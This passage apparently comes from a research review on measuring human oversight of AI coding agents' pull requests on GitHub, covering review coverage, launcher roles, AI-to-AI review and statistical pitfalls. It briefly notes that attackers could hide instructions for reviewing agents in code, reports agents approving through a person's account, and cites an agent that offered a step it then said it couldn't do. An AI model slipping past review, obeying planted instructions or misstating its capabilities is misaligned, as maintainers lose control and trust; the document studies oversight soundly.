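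The fall from over 50% to 12% is the best evidence so far that projects stopped merging agents' work without any visible human involvement. It is weaker evidence that a second person was checking the work, because a comment by the pull request's own author counts as human review in this study. The researchers found that independent review grew only modestly and that most of the change came from more pull requests receiving any review at all. Some of the improvement could therefore come from launchers starting to reply to review bots on their own pull requests. The trend also describes pull requests rather than individual reviewers, so it cannot show whether reviewers became more or less careful with experience.

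### When the launcher is the only person involved

Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion. They calculated each category's share within each project, then averaged those shares across projects.

| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author (for agents, the launcher) | 40.1% | 21.5% |
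| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For people's pull requests, independent review covers the last two rows, or 18.7% + 29.3% = 48.0%. For agents' pull requests, the share depends on whether the agent or the launcher counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the launcher is a separate person checking its work, and independent review covers 40.1% + 4.6% + 20.8% = 65.5%. If the agent is a tool, the launcher is the author, and independent review covers only 4.6% + 20.8% = 25.4%. The same records can therefore be used to conclude that independent review is 17.5 percentage points more common for agents' pull requests than for people's, or 22.6 points less common.

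Differences between projects don't fully explain the large share of agents' pull requests that involve only their author. In comparisons within each of 1,553 projects, agents' pull requests were still significantly more likely than humans' to involve only their author.

Part of the reversal comes from requiring two people for a human pull request, the author and a reviewer, but only one for an agent's, because the person who launched the agent counts as its reviewer. When everyone involved in the change is counted for both, at least two people took part in 48.0% of people's pull requests and 25.4% of agents'. For a study of whether a second person looked, 25.4% is the fairer figure. GitHub similarly doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work. The 65.5% figure is useful for studying whether anyone engaged publicly with what the agent produced. It has no real counterpart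 for human pull requests, since they all have a human author.

The person who launched the agent knows what it was supposed to do, so they are well placed to notice that it misread the request. But if they described the task badly, or want the change merged quickly, they may overlook problems that a colleague would see.

A study also has to identify who launched the agent, and many use the account that opened the pull request as a proxy. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The study added 174,567 human pull requests from the same repositories and period to AIDev's curated subset, then counted pull requests with no feedback except from bots and the account that opened them.

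| Who opened the pull request | Merged pull requests | No outside human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| A person's account, with an agent's help | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| A person's account, with no agent detected | 140,042 | 19.8% |

The difference between 1.7% and 79.0% reflects which account each agent uses as well as how closely people watch it. A launcher's comment counts as outside feedback if the agent opened the pull request from its own account. If the agent used the launcher's account, the same comment doesn't count, because it comes from the pull request's creator. Pooling the two groups gives 63.7%, which isn't representative of either group.

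Chung and Hassan had a similar problem identifying who had started the work. They treated the account behind the first commit as the initiator. By this measure, an agent started at least 96% of pull requests by Copilot, Devin and Cursor, while a person started at least 95.6% of those by Codex and Claude Code. They interpret this as a difference in how much initiative the tools take, but it may partly reflect whose account each tool uses to commit.

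Gao and colleagues also report that newcomers' work with agents received the least scrutiny, the opposite of the pattern for people's own work. They defined newcomers as contributors who had written none of the project's code before its first pull request with an agent. When agents were used, newcomers' merged pull requests had no outside feedback in 86.8% of cases, compared with 60.7% for the main contributors, who had written the most code. The contrast with human work depends on the measure. Without agents, newcomers received more reviews per merged pull request on average than the main contributors (5.5 against 5.0), but they were also more likely to receive no feedback at all (23.0% against 14.7%), as they were with agents. Some newcomers may also have been established developers under another username, because the researchers did not link usernames that belonged to the same person.

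Most agent pull requests seem to involve only one person. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one person was both the only reviewer and the only human committer. Adding the cases with one reviewer and no human commits raises the share to 88.7%. The first group contains 19,488 pull requests, or 77.1% of the full sample, so the published 78.9% is probably based on a smaller total.

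This result is better evidence of how few people were involved than of how much they checked. The researchers' list of participants includes anyone who merged or closed the pull request. Their count of reviewers appears to include these people too, since it would otherwise be hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' finding that people had commented on only 15.9% of pull requests in the same curated subset. The "committer" may also be the agent, since Codex often leaves no sign of itself in a commit made through the developer's account. Many projects also had few other people who could review a change. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests each, while larger ones averaged fewer than seven.

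### Reviews by other agents

A growing share of reviews comes from agents. Some products, such as CodeRabbit, only review code, while Copilot, Codex and others both write and review it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that AI products had reviewed 248,641 (8.8%) of the 2,830,284 agent pull requests it identified in GitHub events from January 2024 to April 2026. The quarterly number of reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

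The product that wrote the code often reviewed it too, in 208,145 of the pull requests. A different product reviewed 45,269, and 4,773 had both kinds of review. Among pull requests with an AI review, the product that wrote the code reviewed 95.7% of Copilot's, 54.1% of Codex's and 0.5% of Claude Code's.

The 8.8% is much lower than the share in Duma and colleagues' data, where agents had reviewed 34.7% of agent pull requests. The projects in AIDev's curated subset are more popular, and the two studies used different detection rules. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb required an agent's signature in the text or an account that its vendor controls. Their counts are minimums because this rule excluded about 1.7 million possible agent pull requests, nearly all of which had only a branch name to suggest an agent. They also looked only at AI reviews, so some of the 248,641 pull requests probably had a human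 reviewer too.

The median time from opening a pull request to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when different products wrote and reviewed the code and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both, although many timestamps were missing. If a study counts AI reviews toward review coverage, installing a bot can bring a project close to full coverage overnight without anyone reading more code.

### Whether an agent's review can replace a person's

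In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most reviewing. The argument starts from what code review is for, which is to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its code is changing. An agent can read the whole file, its history and the tests along with the edited lines, and it can try out a fix immediately. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, the best agents resolved more than 80% of tasks. Agents also don't get tired, and developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review.

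Monperrus also argues that human review of agents' code gives false assurance. The code usually looks plausible and passes its tests, so reviewers approve it without analyzing it closely enough to find subtle errors. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and reviewers have less time for each change. Monperrus would have an independent agent review routine changes and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where a named person must take legal responsibility.

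Monperrus considers several objections. An agent may miss a defect and approve the change without expressing any doubt, so Monperrus proposes requiring agreement between several agents and training them to report uncertainty. A reviewing agent may also miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both run on the same model, so Monperrus recommends that specialised models check security. An attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and Monperrus accepts that this problem has no complete solution. The paper also argues that projects should deal with architecture and ethics elsewhere, such as in design documents, because reviewers of individual changes rarely catch such problems.

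The criticism of human review is the strongest part of this case, and it fits what developers have said in interviews about skimming agents' code and relying on tests. One of Bashi's engineers told Manji that reviewing added little when it meant reading only the changed lines, "like a model would", but that it mattered when they tested the change against something outside those lines, such as boundary values.

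The claim that agents can serve every purpose of review is less well supported. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix a problem that has already been described, but a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has mentioned. The paper gives no separate argument about team awareness, and it concedes that teams may lose informal conversations that pass on knowledge. It is also unclear how independent two agents are, so approvals by three agents may amount to little more than one check. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that different products may run on the same model, and that public records don't identify the models or the true defects. To test this, they propose planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same, related and unrelated models.

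Others reply that agents and people do different kinds of checks. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared their review comments and found that agents concentrated on defects and code improvements, usually stating a weakness and its fix together. People more often asked questions, discussed testing and shared knowledge. Comments aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of people's feedback on human-written code and 17% of their feedback on agent-written code. Practitioners in the documents Agarwal and colleagues analysed also said that a team comes to know its code and feel responsible for it partly by reviewing it.

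The comparison of comments covers what reviewers write, not which faults they catch. An agent's makers could have it ask more questions, and people's questions may not prevent much harm. It therefore doesn't show that human review makes software safer, but the comparison does give a reason not to treat human and agent review as interchangeable.

A study of human oversight can avoid settling this dispute by reporting agents' reviews separately from people's. An agent that catches every defect in a change improves the software, but its review is not evidence that a person knew about the change or had a chance to stop it.

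### Choices a study has to state

Readers can interpret a coverage figure only if they know the unit, the weighting, the denominator and the launcher's role.

A study can count the pull requests that people took part in, which shows how often they joined in, or the review comments they wrote, which shows how much of the conversation was human. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, only the second measure showed a gap between agents' and people's pull requests. People took part in about 30% of both, but they wrote 27.5% of the review comments on agents' pull requests and 44.1% of those on people's.

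The unreviewed rate depends on how projects are weighted. Suppose one project merges 980 agent pull requests and leaves 49 unreviewed (5%), a second merges 10 and reviews them all, and a third merges 10 and reviews none. Pooling the pull requests gives an unreviewed rate of 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%. Averaging the three projects' rates gives 35%, and their median is 5%. Agarwal and colleagues' figures differ partly for this reason. The 12% for February 2026 comes from pooling pull requests, while the 34.5% in their breakdown comes from averaging projects over the whole period, including the early months when most agent work went unreviewed. The median project's rate was near zero in every month. Pooling is suitable for estimating how much unreviewed code enters public software, while averaging projects is suitable for describing how a typical project behaves.

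A comparison of approval rates for agents and people can reverse depending on whether it includes all pull requests or only merged ones. In *Merged, Not Measured*, third parties approved 35% of all agent pull requests and 53% of all human ones. But maintainers merged only 12% of unapproved agent pull requests, while 61% of unapproved human ones were merged, usually by their authors. Out of 100 agent pull requests, about 33 were approved and merged and 8 were merged without approval. Out of 100 human ones, the numbers were about 51 and 29. Third parties had therefore approved about 81% of merged agent pull requests and 64% of merged human ones. Merged pull requests are usually the right group for studying oversight, because only those changes took effect. Including rejected pull requests is better for studying how maintainers divide their attention.

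The safest way to handle the launcher's role is to publish the counts behind the percentages: how many pull requests had no human participant, only the launcher, one other person, or several others. The study should report these counts separately for pull requests that agents opened from their own accounts and those opened from a person's account, and say how it identified the launcher in each case. Other researchers can then calculate coverage using the definition that suits their question.

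## Measuring how closely reviewers looked

Review coverage counts a quick "LGTM" and an hour of careful reading equally. To tell them apart, researchers use proxies for scrutiny that often accompany careful reading, such as comments, requests for changes and the time a review takes. But all of these can also rise or fall when reviewers' attention stays the same.

### Comments and formal verdicts

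Many comments on pull requests come from bots. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) collected 94,865 comments and reviews on the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. They removed 52,123 entries written by bots and another 13,781 with no text, which probably include many silent approvals. This lowered the average from 2.8 entries per pull request to 0.86.

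Comment counts also depend on how each agent works. In the same data, the choice of agent accounted for about 28% of the variation in comments per pull request, but less than 1% in comment length. Copilot's pull requests received 16,581 of the 28,961 remaining comments. Because Copilot's users correct more of its work in public, a team that switches from Codex to Copilot could leave many more comments without checking any more carefully.

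Counting comments per thousand changed lines is meant to adjust for the size of a change. But the rate falls if a change includes generated files or a copied library, which nobody needs to read line by line. The rate is also erratic for small changes. One comment on a 40-line change gives a rate of 25 per thousand lines, while two comments on a 400-line change give 5. Agarwal and colleagues compared the share of agents' pull requests that had more than 20 comments per thousand lines with the same share for people's. A single comment puts any change of fewer than 50 lines over that threshold, so the difference they found may partly reflect how many small changes each group contained.

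A request for changes seems like firmer evidence, because the reviewer must have found something to object to. However, worse code will attract more requests from equally attentive reviewers. Projects also differ in whether reviewers use the formal verdict or just leave a comment. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimated that differences between repositories accounted for about half of the variation in whether agents' pull requests received a request for changes, after allowing for the agent, the size of the change and the project's popularity.

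Silent approvals become more common when changes are simple, or when reviewers discuss the changes in a call instead of on GitHub. They also increase if a project starts to require approvals, because people who used to merge without leaving a record now have to click a button. Some approvals only look silent because the reviewer left detailed comments on particular lines and then approved with an empty summary, so a script has to check both places. Agents can also submit approvals through a person's account, as they did at Manji's company.

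### Waiting and reading

Suppose a developer opens a pull request at 5 p.m. A colleague starts reading it at 10 a.m. the next day and approves it 20 minutes later, and somebody merges it at 2 p.m. The time to first review is 17 hours and 20 minutes, and the time to merge is 21 hours. Reading took up less than 2% of either. If the colleague had skimmed the change in five minutes, the time to merge might have been the same.

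Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, studied 569,914 reviews from Gerrit and Phabricator, two review tools used by large open-source projects. They measured the time to first response, acceptance and merging, and found that changes sat idle both before the first response and after acceptance. On Phabricator, where somebody has to start each merge by hand, eliminating the wait after acceptance could have shortened reviews by 29% to 63%. A project that turns on automatic merging could therefore merge changes much faster without people reviewing any differently.

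The time between the first response and acceptance includes the author's work on corrections, so it doesn't measure reading time either. Measuring reading time requires private data. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Meta records how long its engineers spend viewing changes, separately from how long a change is in review or waiting for review. GitHub's public records contain nothing equivalent.

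Time to first review depends heavily on workload and priorities. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that reviews finish sooner when the queue is short, the change is small and the author knows the project. In Nachuma and Zibran's *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), agents' pull requests that waited longer for a first review were more likely to be merged. The researchers attribute this to how projects set priorities. This measure has to leave out AI reviews because those that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb timed typically arrived within minutes.

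*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) identified the volume of bot activity as the main factor associated with longer resolution times. A pull request that stayed open for a long time and shows a lot of activity may therefore have had very little human attention.

An average time can also change because the mix of pull requests going through review changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company in which the share of merged changes with a substantive human review fell from about 48% to 21%. The company's overall cycle time recovered in 2026 after a slow 2025, as more changes bypassed substantive review. Review itself had not become faster. Among changes that received a substantive review, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more, compared with 63 hours before output rose.

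Very short times are more informative, because they limit how long anyone could have spent reading after the pull request opened. In AIDev's curated subset, Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, while those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, maintainers merged 9.6% of agents' resolved pull requests and 2.9% of people's within two minutes with no review or comment. Two minutes is too short to review much code, but the launcher may have read it before opening the pull request, so these figures don't show how often nobody read the code.

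### Longer conversations about agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025 in 300 GitHub projects, each with at least 100 stars and 100 pull requests reviewed by AI agents. Each conversation was about one block of changed lines. People started 116,874 conversations about code classed as human-written, but only 6,519 about agents' code. AI reviewers started the rest.

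The study reports that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds when reviewing agents' code. A "round" here is a single comment, so the average was about 1.97 comments per conversation instead of 1.76, or roughly one extra comment in every five conversations.

Those totals include replies by the code's author. Agents replied in about two thirds of the conversations about their code, so they wrote at least 0.66 comments per conversation and people wrote at most about 1.3. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, almost all by people. People therefore wrote fewer comments per conversation about agents' code, even though those conversations were longer. Reviewers may not have written less, however, because the 1.76 includes replies from human authors, which the study doesn't count separately.

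Extra rounds of review could mean closer scrutiny, since a reviewer who distrusts an agent may ask more follow-up questions and check each correction. Extra rounds could also mean worse code, because a reviewer paying the same attention will have more to say about code with more faults. Sometimes the agent is just hard to work with. In one 16-comment exchange on the Agoric project, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one. The exchange took up the reviewer's time but added little scrutiny of the code.

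Some of the discussion seems to have consisted of instructions. About 33% of people's comments on agents' code made a suggestion without asking a question or identifying a weakness, compared with 12% of their comments on human-written code. These suggestions may resemble the steering comments in AIDev.

The study also checked whether a related code change followed. For human-written code, this happened in 47.6% of conversations. The figure for agents' code was 17.5%, but it counts changes only from conversations that ended before the agent replied. If about two thirds of conversations continued after the agent replied, then roughly half of the rest led to a change, much the same as for human-written code. The study also counts a change only if the pull request was merged. It identified agents by their account names, so its agent group probably consists largely of tools with their own accounts,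 such as Copilot and Devin. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, projects merged only 43% of Copilot's pull requests and 54% of Devin's. Some of the agents' corrections therefore wouldn't count because the project later rejected the whole pull request.

Reviewers may leave more comments because they looked more closely or because the code was worse. Telling the two apart requires an independent measure of the code's quality or a comparison of reviewers who saw the same code.

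### Fewer comments per line in AI research projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that AI companies test whether their researchers can explain AI-written work without AI help. To see how much attention people give such work, they measured review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations involved in AI development. They compared the first three months of 2024, when their rules detected no AI-written pull requests, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter, the rules detected AI in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum estimate of the true share.

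A merged pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks of its opening. People reviewed close to 80% of the changes without detected AI in both periods. The rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. In June 2026, the rates were 78.8% for changes without detected AI and 71.2% for AI changes.

Those rates pool all pull requests. The researchers also averaged the repositories' rates, weighting each repository by its number of core contributors. With this weighting, the June rates were 78.2% and 78.1%. The gap in the pooled figures therefore probably comes largely from repositories with many AI changes, relatively few core contributors and less review.

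The researchers put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Much of the fall came from changes in which repositories were in the study, since the June figure was 44% in repositories active in every quarter. The researchers also didn't check whether these accounts used AI, so the drop doesn't measure how people review agents' work.

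The study's most striking result is the fall in comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, AI changes received comments at 36% of the early-2024 rate, and other changes at 46% of that rate. Both figures cover only reviewed changes. They include only comments that people other than the author attached to particular lines, up to 20 per reviewer on each pull request. The line counts include every added and deleted line, even in generated files, up to 20,000 per pull request.

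The appendix gives enough detail to separate the number of comments from the size of the changes.

| Reviewed pull requests | Lines changed, mean | Comments, mean | Comments per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, no AI detected | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

Comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, and by June 2026 they were almost the same with and without detected AI. Most of the fall in comments per line happened because changes got larger. AI changes had fewer comments per line in June only because they were larger.

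Bodkin and colleagues think the decline suggests reduced attention, which is reasonable because people had more code to check and wrote fewer comments about it. But automated reviewers may have caught small faults first, leaving people less to point out. Generated files or tests may also have made up a growing share of the lines. And since only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests outside the very active accounts had any human comment on a particular line, the averages depend on a minority of changes. The researchers themselves warn that the measure, whether stable or falling, doesn't prove whether people understand the code.

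### The wording of comments

If reviewers become less careful, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for this in 10,104 comments left by repeat reviewers on particular lines of agents' code in AIDev. These reviewers approved more often as they gained experience. The researchers put each reviewer's comments in order, divided them into ten stages and calculated four standard text measures.

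| Measure | What it captures | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Entropy | Unpredictability of the words, in bits per word | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | Code names, file paths and line references, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Constructiveness | Share of comments with an action verb, question mark or code block | 0.733 | 0.707 |

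None of the measures showed a significant trend, even when the researchers kept only comments of at least 15 words. However, these measures are crude for such short texts. The median comment had 11 words. Entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is each distinct word's share of the comment and the sum runs over all the distinct words. An 11-word comment that repeats no word has an entropy of log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, whatever its content, so entropy largely reflects length. The constructiveness measure gives a pointless question the same score as a perceptive one. All four measures also miss the changes on which a reviewer wrote nothing. Someone who stopped commenting on half of the pull requests they reviewed, but wrote as before on the rest, would show no decline.

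The researchers did find a change in reviewers' comments using sentence embeddings. A language model converts each comment into a list of 384 numbers, and comments with similar meanings get similar lists. For each of 342 reviewers, the researchers averaged the lists separately for the earlier and later halves of the reviewer's comments, then measured the distance between the two averages. The mean distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each reviewer's comments into a random order.

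A classifier based on the embeddings could also tell later comments from earlier ones, but not very well. Given a group of five consecutive comments, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "later" guesses that were right with the share of later groups it found, was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for the same baseline.

The distance measures how much a reviewer's comments changed, not whether they got better or worse, so this drift isn't evidence of worse reviewing. A reviewer who learned to ask more searching questions would drift too. The reviewers also didn't change in a common direction. Some of the drift may come from the work itself, since the mix of topics shifted in these data, and a person who reviews database code in March and a website's design in June will write about different things.

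The random shuffle probably makes the drift look larger than it is. Comments on the same pull request tend to resemble each other, and shuffling them individually spreads them across both halves. Shuffling whole pull requests would be a fairer test. The study also has no data on defects that reviewers missed, so its classifier can recognize later comments but can't tell whether a comment was careless.

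### Measures to report together

A study can avoid relying on any one proxy by reporting a few simple measures, separately for agents' and people's changes.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | Leave out bots, agents, the author and the launcher; report the share with no comments as well as the mean |
| Size of the change | Median changed lines, without generated or copied files |
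| Silent approvals | Human approvals with neither a summary nor comments on lines, as a share of all human approvals |
| Comments that led to a change | Share of human comments that the author addressed before the pull request was merged or closed |
| Very fast merges | Share merged within two minutes of being ready for review |

Comments and the size of code changes should be reported in separate rows so that readers can see which one changed. If comments fall and silent approvals rise while the size of code changes stays the same, it becomes more plausible that reviewers are paying less attention. If comments fall but a larger share of them lead to revisions, reviewers may just be leaving out trivial remarks. Time to merge is worth reporting as background, but it shouldn't count as a measure of scrutiny.

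Researchers should then read a random sample of the reviews. Nachuma and Zibran provide a useful model. They examined 60 agent pull requests, half of them merged, and assigned each a main reason for its outcome from a codebook written in advance, settling disagreements by discussion. In 32 cases, the main reason was that reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent acted on it, and 30 of those pull requests were merged.

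A study of scrutiny needs a codebook about what the reviewer did. Coders could record whether a comment identifies a specific fault, refers to code outside the changed lines or reports a test result. They can judge these more consistently than whether a comment is "substantive", a distinction that Duma and colleagues had to abandon. Two people should code each review independently and report how often they agreed. As far as possible, they shouldn't know whether an agent wrote the code or whether the project merged it. A sample of 200 reviews per group would estimate a share near 50% to within about 7 percentage points.

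The sample can reverse a comparison based on comment counts. If agents' pull requests average 2.0 human comments and people's average 1.2, but 30% of the comments on agents' work identify a specific fault, compared with 60% for people's, then agents' pull requests average 0.6 comments that identify a specific fault and people's average 0.72.

Silent approvals can't be hand-coded because they contain no comments to read. Researchers could instead ask a sample of these reviewers within a few days what they had checked, though people may overstate how careful they were.

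## Comparing agent and human changes fairly

Even if a study measures scrutiny well and finds that people review agents' changes less closely, the reasons may have little to do with agents. Agents may work mostly in projects where people review very little, or on tasks that need little review. The agents' changes in a dataset are also far from a random sample of what agents produce.

### From all agent work to the sample studied

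| Selection step | What drops out | Likely error in the estimate of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Public projects | Private code | Unclear: some companies require approval for every change, but many private prototypes get no review |
| Popular projects | Small and personal projects | Too high, because small projects have fewer reviewers |
| Visible attribution | Unmarked agent work | Probably too high, if reviewers are stricter with work they know an agent wrote |
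| Work the launcher chose to submit | Results the launcher threw away | Too low, because rejecting a result in private is also oversight |
| Survival until collection | Deleted projects and pull requests | Too high if abandoned projects reviewed less; too low if maintainers delete the spam they reject |

The popularity filter removes the most. AIDev's curated subset contains 2.4% of the full dataset's projects and 3.6% of its pull requests.

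The effect of attribution is less certain. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026), 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human ones. But the paper also cites an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a code revision as AI-written made no clear difference to whether they accepted it. Developers who label their AI-written code are probably not typical. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes attribution as strategic communication rather than simple transparency.

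Projects and pull requests can disappear quickly. When Russo went back to 404 repositories in AIDev to collect human pull requests for comparison, 33 were no longer accessible. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, lost seven pull requests between downloading and reading them.

Researchers then apply filters of their own. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, started with 28,769 agent pull requests. They dropped developers who had opened no pull requests before 2025, so that their measure of experience would predate agents. They also dropped pull requests that were still open and developers who had used agents in more than one repository. This left 9,427 pull requests, about a third. They analyzed review only in the 6,819 that projects had merged, of which 1,501 had review comments.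 Each filter was reasonable, but together they removed many newcomers, whose agent work received the least outside feedback in Gao and colleagues' data. Review was therefore probably less common among all agent pull requests than in this sample.

### Why the two groups differ

A confounder is something that affects both whether an agent writes a change and how people review it. The main relationships can be drawn with arrows:

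- Task, repository norms and the launcher's standing → whether an agent writes the change
- Task, repository norms and the launcher's standing → how closely people review it
- Use of an agent → size of the change and how the agent submits it → review
- Review and code quality → merge

A fair comparison has to adjust for the task, the repository and the launcher's standing. Whether to adjust for size depends on the question. Large tasks need large changes whoever does them, so size partly reflects the task. But an agent may write more lines than a person would for the same task, in which case adjusting for size removes part of the agent's effect on reviewers.

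Task type matters for review. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that people left an average of 1.00 comments on Devin's documentation changes and 0.32 on its bug fixes. Projects accepted 61% of Copilot's documentation changes and 38% of its new features. But the mix of tasks explains almost none of the gap in acceptance rates between Copilot and Codex. Applying Copilot's acceptance rate for each task type to Codex's mix of tasks gives about 43%, the same as Copilot's actual rate and far below Codex's 83%.

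The role of the person who launched an agent matters because a project's owner can often merge a change without asking anyone. In the repositories where Russo compared agents' and people's pull requests, owners or members had launched 43.8% of the agents' pull requests but written only 27.8% of the people's. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers with less experience of a project were more likely to merge agents' work without running any automated checks.

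How an agent submits its work can distort a comparison even between changes by the same agent. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether projects merged agent pull requests more often when the commits credited a co-author, usually a person. The merge rate was 41 points higher with a credit among Copilot's pull requests, and 34 points higher among Devin's. Overall, though, projects merged 53.8% of pull requests with a credit and 79.8% of those without. These overall figures make human involvement look harmful because Codex rarely adds credits and has a high merge rate.

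Those advantages were also misleading. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repositories, Devin's advantage shrank to 1.6 points, though Copilot's was still 36 points. More than half of Copilot's pull requests without a credit were drafts marked as work in progress, usually with a single commit. Among pull requests with several commits, the difference was 4.8 points and not statistically significant. However, only 38 of these had no credit, so a difference of 20 points could easily have gone undetected. Comparing only pull requests with several commits may also hide a real benefit, because human involvement often leads to more commits.

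### A gap that disappears within each repository

Suppose that two repositories treat agents' and people's pull requests exactly alike, but one reviews far more than the other.

| Repository | Agents' pull requests reviewed | People's pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| B | 180 of 900 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 830 of 1,000 (83%) |

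The pooled figures show a gap of 56 percentage points, although neither repository reviews agents' work less often than human work. The gap arises entirely because most of the agents' work is in the repository that reviews little. The effect was milder in Duma and colleagues' data, where nearly all of the apparent gap in human participation disappeared when the comparison was limited to repositories with both agent and human changes.

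### How much depends on the repository

In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo measured how strongly outcomes depend on where an agent works. The main outcome was resolution time, the time until somebody merged or closed the pull request. The study used 26,694 resolved pull requests from 403 repositories with at least ten agent pull requests each. It split the variation in resolution time into τ², the variance between repositories, and σ², the variance within them. The share between repositories is called the intraclass correlation:

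ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Before adjustment, differences between repositories accounted for half of the variation. Adjusting for the agent, the size of the change, the task, the date and the repository's popularity, language and activity reduced this share to 40%. Also adjusting for the size and age of the codebase left it at 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 52%. Removing a single repository lowered the estimate to 31%.

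After adjustment, the share was 61% for the number of comments, 26% for rejection and 78% for whether a pull request received any review or comment. The figures for the two yes-or-no outcomes use a different statistical scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for the number of comments. The 78% matters most for research on oversight because it means that whether an agent's work gets a visible response depends heavily on the project.

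Russo then compared agents' and people's pull requests in 280 shared repositories. The variance in resolution time between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, an agent's pull request took about 2.8 times as long as usual to resolve, and a person's took 2.2 times as long. Resolution time therefore depended more on the repository for agents' pull requests, but it was not necessarily longer on average.

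The size of this difference depends on details of the method. The records of people's pull requests ran until June 2026, while those for agents stopped at the end of July 2025. Before Russo applied the same cutoff to both, the ratio was 1.39. Agents' pull requests also varied more in size between repositories than people's did, even though authors set the initial size before review begins. Some of the difference may therefore come from how projects use agents rather than how they review agents' work.

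An earlier version of *Govern the Repository, Not the Agent* concluded that the risk was a property of the "ecosystem", not the agent. The current version makes the more defensible claim that the remaining variation has no identified source. The launcher's standing accounted for at most about a tenth of it. Written policies on agents' contributions accounted for almost none, but only 7 of 316 repositories had such a policy when they received agents' pull requests.

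The study doesn't re-rank the agents with the repository held fixed. Of the 392 repositories in the fullest model, 285 had received pull requests from only one agent, so they can't be used to compare agents directly. The other 107 could in principle support a ranking. Without one, pooled merge rates can't show whether an agent writes better code or works in projects that accept agent pull requests more readily. The difference between projects could have a large effect. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects accepted 33% of agents' performance fixes if they had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, and 84% if they had merged more than 90%.

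### Studying only merged or reviewed changes

Selecting changes by their outcome, such as studying only merged ones, can create an association that doesn't exist among all changes. Suppose people review 50 of 100 agent changes and 50 of 100 human changes, and merge 40 of the reviewed changes in each group. Human authors merge 30 of their own unreviewed changes, while only 10 of the agents' unreviewed changes are merged. Among merged changes, 40 of the agents' 50 (80%) were reviewed, compared with 40 of the humans' 70 (57%). Agent changes appear to be reviewed more often, although people reviewed half of the changes in each group.

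Studying only reviewed changes causes a different problem, because projects may select agents' and people's changes for review differently. Suppose agents and people each write 100 changes, and 20 in each group contain a fault. Reviewers read all of the people's changes but only 40 of the agents', including all 20 faulty ones because they look risky. Faults then appear in 20% of people's reviewed changes and 50% of agents'. Counting reviewers' requests for changes would probably make agents' code look worse than people's. Real projects do seem to review agents' changes more selectively. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects were much more likely to skip review for agents' test changes than for agents' bug fixes, while the rate of skipped review varied little across types of human changes.

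### What merge and rejection labels mean

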